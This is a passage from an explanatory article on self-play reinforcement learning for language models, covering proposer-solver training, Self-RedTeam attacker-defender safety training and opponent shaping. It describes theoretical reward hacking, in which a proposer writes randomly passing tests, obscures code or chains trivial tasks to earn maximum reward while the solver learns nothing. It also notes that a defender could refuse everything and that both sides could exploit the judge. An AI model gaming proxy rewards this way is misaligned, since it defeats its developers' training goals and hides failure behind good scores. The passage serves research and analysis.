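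The penalty widened the gap between the rewards for valid and invalid questions, so it didn't make invalid ones more attractive. Adding 0.1 to every reward would bring invalid questions back to 0 without changing the best policy, and no update would then push the model away from its own output. A suitable baseline might also have prevented the collapse. Absolute Zero, which keeps a separate baseline for each role and type of task, trains successfully even though it gives −1 for formatting errors. Running Search Self-play with both the penalty and a baseline would test this explanation.

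The solver's reward rose during the collapse as it overfit to a shrinking variety of questions. Whenever the proposer produced too few valid questions, the system filled the batch with old ones. The main version clears its store of old questions every ten steps, but this run never cleared it. Keeping old questions probably doesn't explain the collapse by itself, because a run that kept them without the penalty raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Base from 22.3 to 44.4, compared with 48.7 when the store was cleared regularly.

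### Problems that teach nothing

In Go, a player can win reliably only by playing well, but Wei and colleagues describe several strategies that would earn a proposer the best possible reward while the solver learned nothing useful. They derived these strategies in theory and did not report seeing them in training.

The proposer could exploit its reward by writing a test that passes at random. If the test passes 26 per cent of the time whatever the solver does, the proposer earns its maximum of 0.37 on average, indefinitely, while the solver trains on a random reward. A rule against random tests wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a test could compute its result from the exact text of the solution in a way that looks random. Even if the proposer couldn't change the tests, it could put the random behaviour in the program and make the code too obscure for the solver to find it.

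A proposer with fewer options could still keep to one narrow kind of problem and adjust its difficulty. It could ask for the product of longer and longer numbers, or chain easy tasks together. If the solver gets each task right 80 per cent of the time, a chain of six has a solve rate of 26 per cent. Once the solver reaches 90 per cent per task, a chain of 13 brings the rate back to about 25 per cent. The proposer's reward stays near its peak, although the solver practises only one kind of problem.

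Wei and colleagues therefore advise against fully optimising the proposer's reward. They recommend basing problems on a large variety of real software and keeping the proposer close to its original instructions. The usual advice for two-player zero-sum games is the opposite, because more training should bring both players closer to equilibrium and make them harder to exploit. The proposer's reward, however, is only a proxy for how much the solver learns, and a more capable proposer may find more ways to increase its reward without helping the solver learn.

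### Entropy in each role

Chae and colleagues measured entropy while training two Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, by the Absolute Zero method. Entropy fell in both, although a proposer that always wrote different problems might be expected to keep the model's policy varied. It stayed higher when the models proposed problems than when they solved them, possibly because many different problems can earn a good reward, while a given problem may have few correct answers.

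In another run with the 3-billion-parameter model, Chae and colleagues stopped the updates from the proposer role, and entropy stayed higher. They suggest that updates from two roles put twice as much pressure on the policy. The proposer still changed, though, because it shares its weights with the solver, which was still being updated. Entropy may have fallen more slowly because there were fewer updates, so a fairer comparison would use the same total number of updates in both runs.

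The problems became harder as training went on. Chae and colleagues took 800 problems from different stages of training and had both the trained and the original 7-billion-parameter model attempt each one eight times. Later problems had lower solve rates and led to longer answers. The trained models did better when given a few attempts, while the original models did better when given many, as also happens with ordinary training on checkable answers. The difference at many attempts wasn't statistically significant, so self-play may preserve more variety than ordinary training does, but the evidence is weak.

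### Attackers and defenders

Developers also use opponents to make models safer. Traditionally, attackers look for prompts that get harmful answers from a fixed model, and the developer then trains the model to resist them. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), Mickel Liu, Liwei Jiang and colleagues instead proposed Self-RedTeam, in which one model alternates between attacking and defending and a separate model judges the result. The attacker earns reward when the defender gives a harmful answer, and the defender earns reward when its answer is safe. A defender could earn that reward by refusing every request, so training must also reward it for helping with harmless ones.

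Self-RedTeam's attacker found more varied attacks than one trained against a fixed defender, and its defender was more robust than one trained against a fixed attacker. A fixed opponent encourages repetition. Suppose one kind of attack works 60 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent. Against a fixed defender, reward alone leads the attacker to use only the first kind. If the defender learns to block half of the first kind's successful attacks, that kind works only 30 per cent of the time and the second becomes the better choice.

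Even if attacks vary over the course of training, the attacker may use mostly one kind at a time. The defender may then forget how to handle earlier kinds, and the two may cycle as in rock-paper-scissors. Keeping old attackers in the pool of opponents, as leagues do, could reduce this forgetting. Liu, Jiang and colleagues show that the defender would answer every attack safely if training reached a Nash equilibrium, though training may fail to reach one, as it can in games. Any such result also depends on the judge, because both sides can learn to exploit its mistakes.

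### Influencing how an opponent learns

An agent can also plan for the effect of its actions on what its opponent learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping, although it doesn't change the reward function. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested it with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, in repeated games with two actions per player.

Each trial consists of five episodes of 20 rounds. An ordinary learner updates its policy with PPO after every episode to increase its reward per episode. The shaper updates only after all five episodes, to increase its total reward over the 100 rounds. Its prompt contains the actions from the last round and the number of times each combination of actions has occurred in the trial, so it can detect how its opponent is changing.

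Suppose the shaper loses 10 points by making a concession in the first episode, but the concession changes the opponent's policy so that the shaper earns an extra 0.5 points in each of the remaining 80 rounds. The shaper gains a net 30 points over the trial. An agent that maximises the reward of a single episode would count only the loss of 10.

The prisoner's dilemma has the same incentives as the choice between keeping a high price and undercutting a rival. Two ordinary learners ended up always defecting, for an average of 1 point per round. Like the pricing agents that learned to keep prices high, they could remember the previous round, so memory alone wasn't enough for cooperation. When a shaper replaced one of the learners, it steered the other towards outcomes the shaper could exploit. Garcia Segura and colleagues report the same for matching pennies and for chicken, where each player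 wants the other to give way. In two games that reward cooperation, shaping helped the players coordinate and increased their joint reward.

The matching pennies result shows that a player who adjusts predictably to recent outcomes can be led away from the safe, even mixture of heads and tails. However, the experiment gave the shaper considerable advantages: a longer memory, a longer planning horizon, and an opponent that treated it as a fixed part of the environment. An opponent that also planned for the effects of learning might be much harder to steer.
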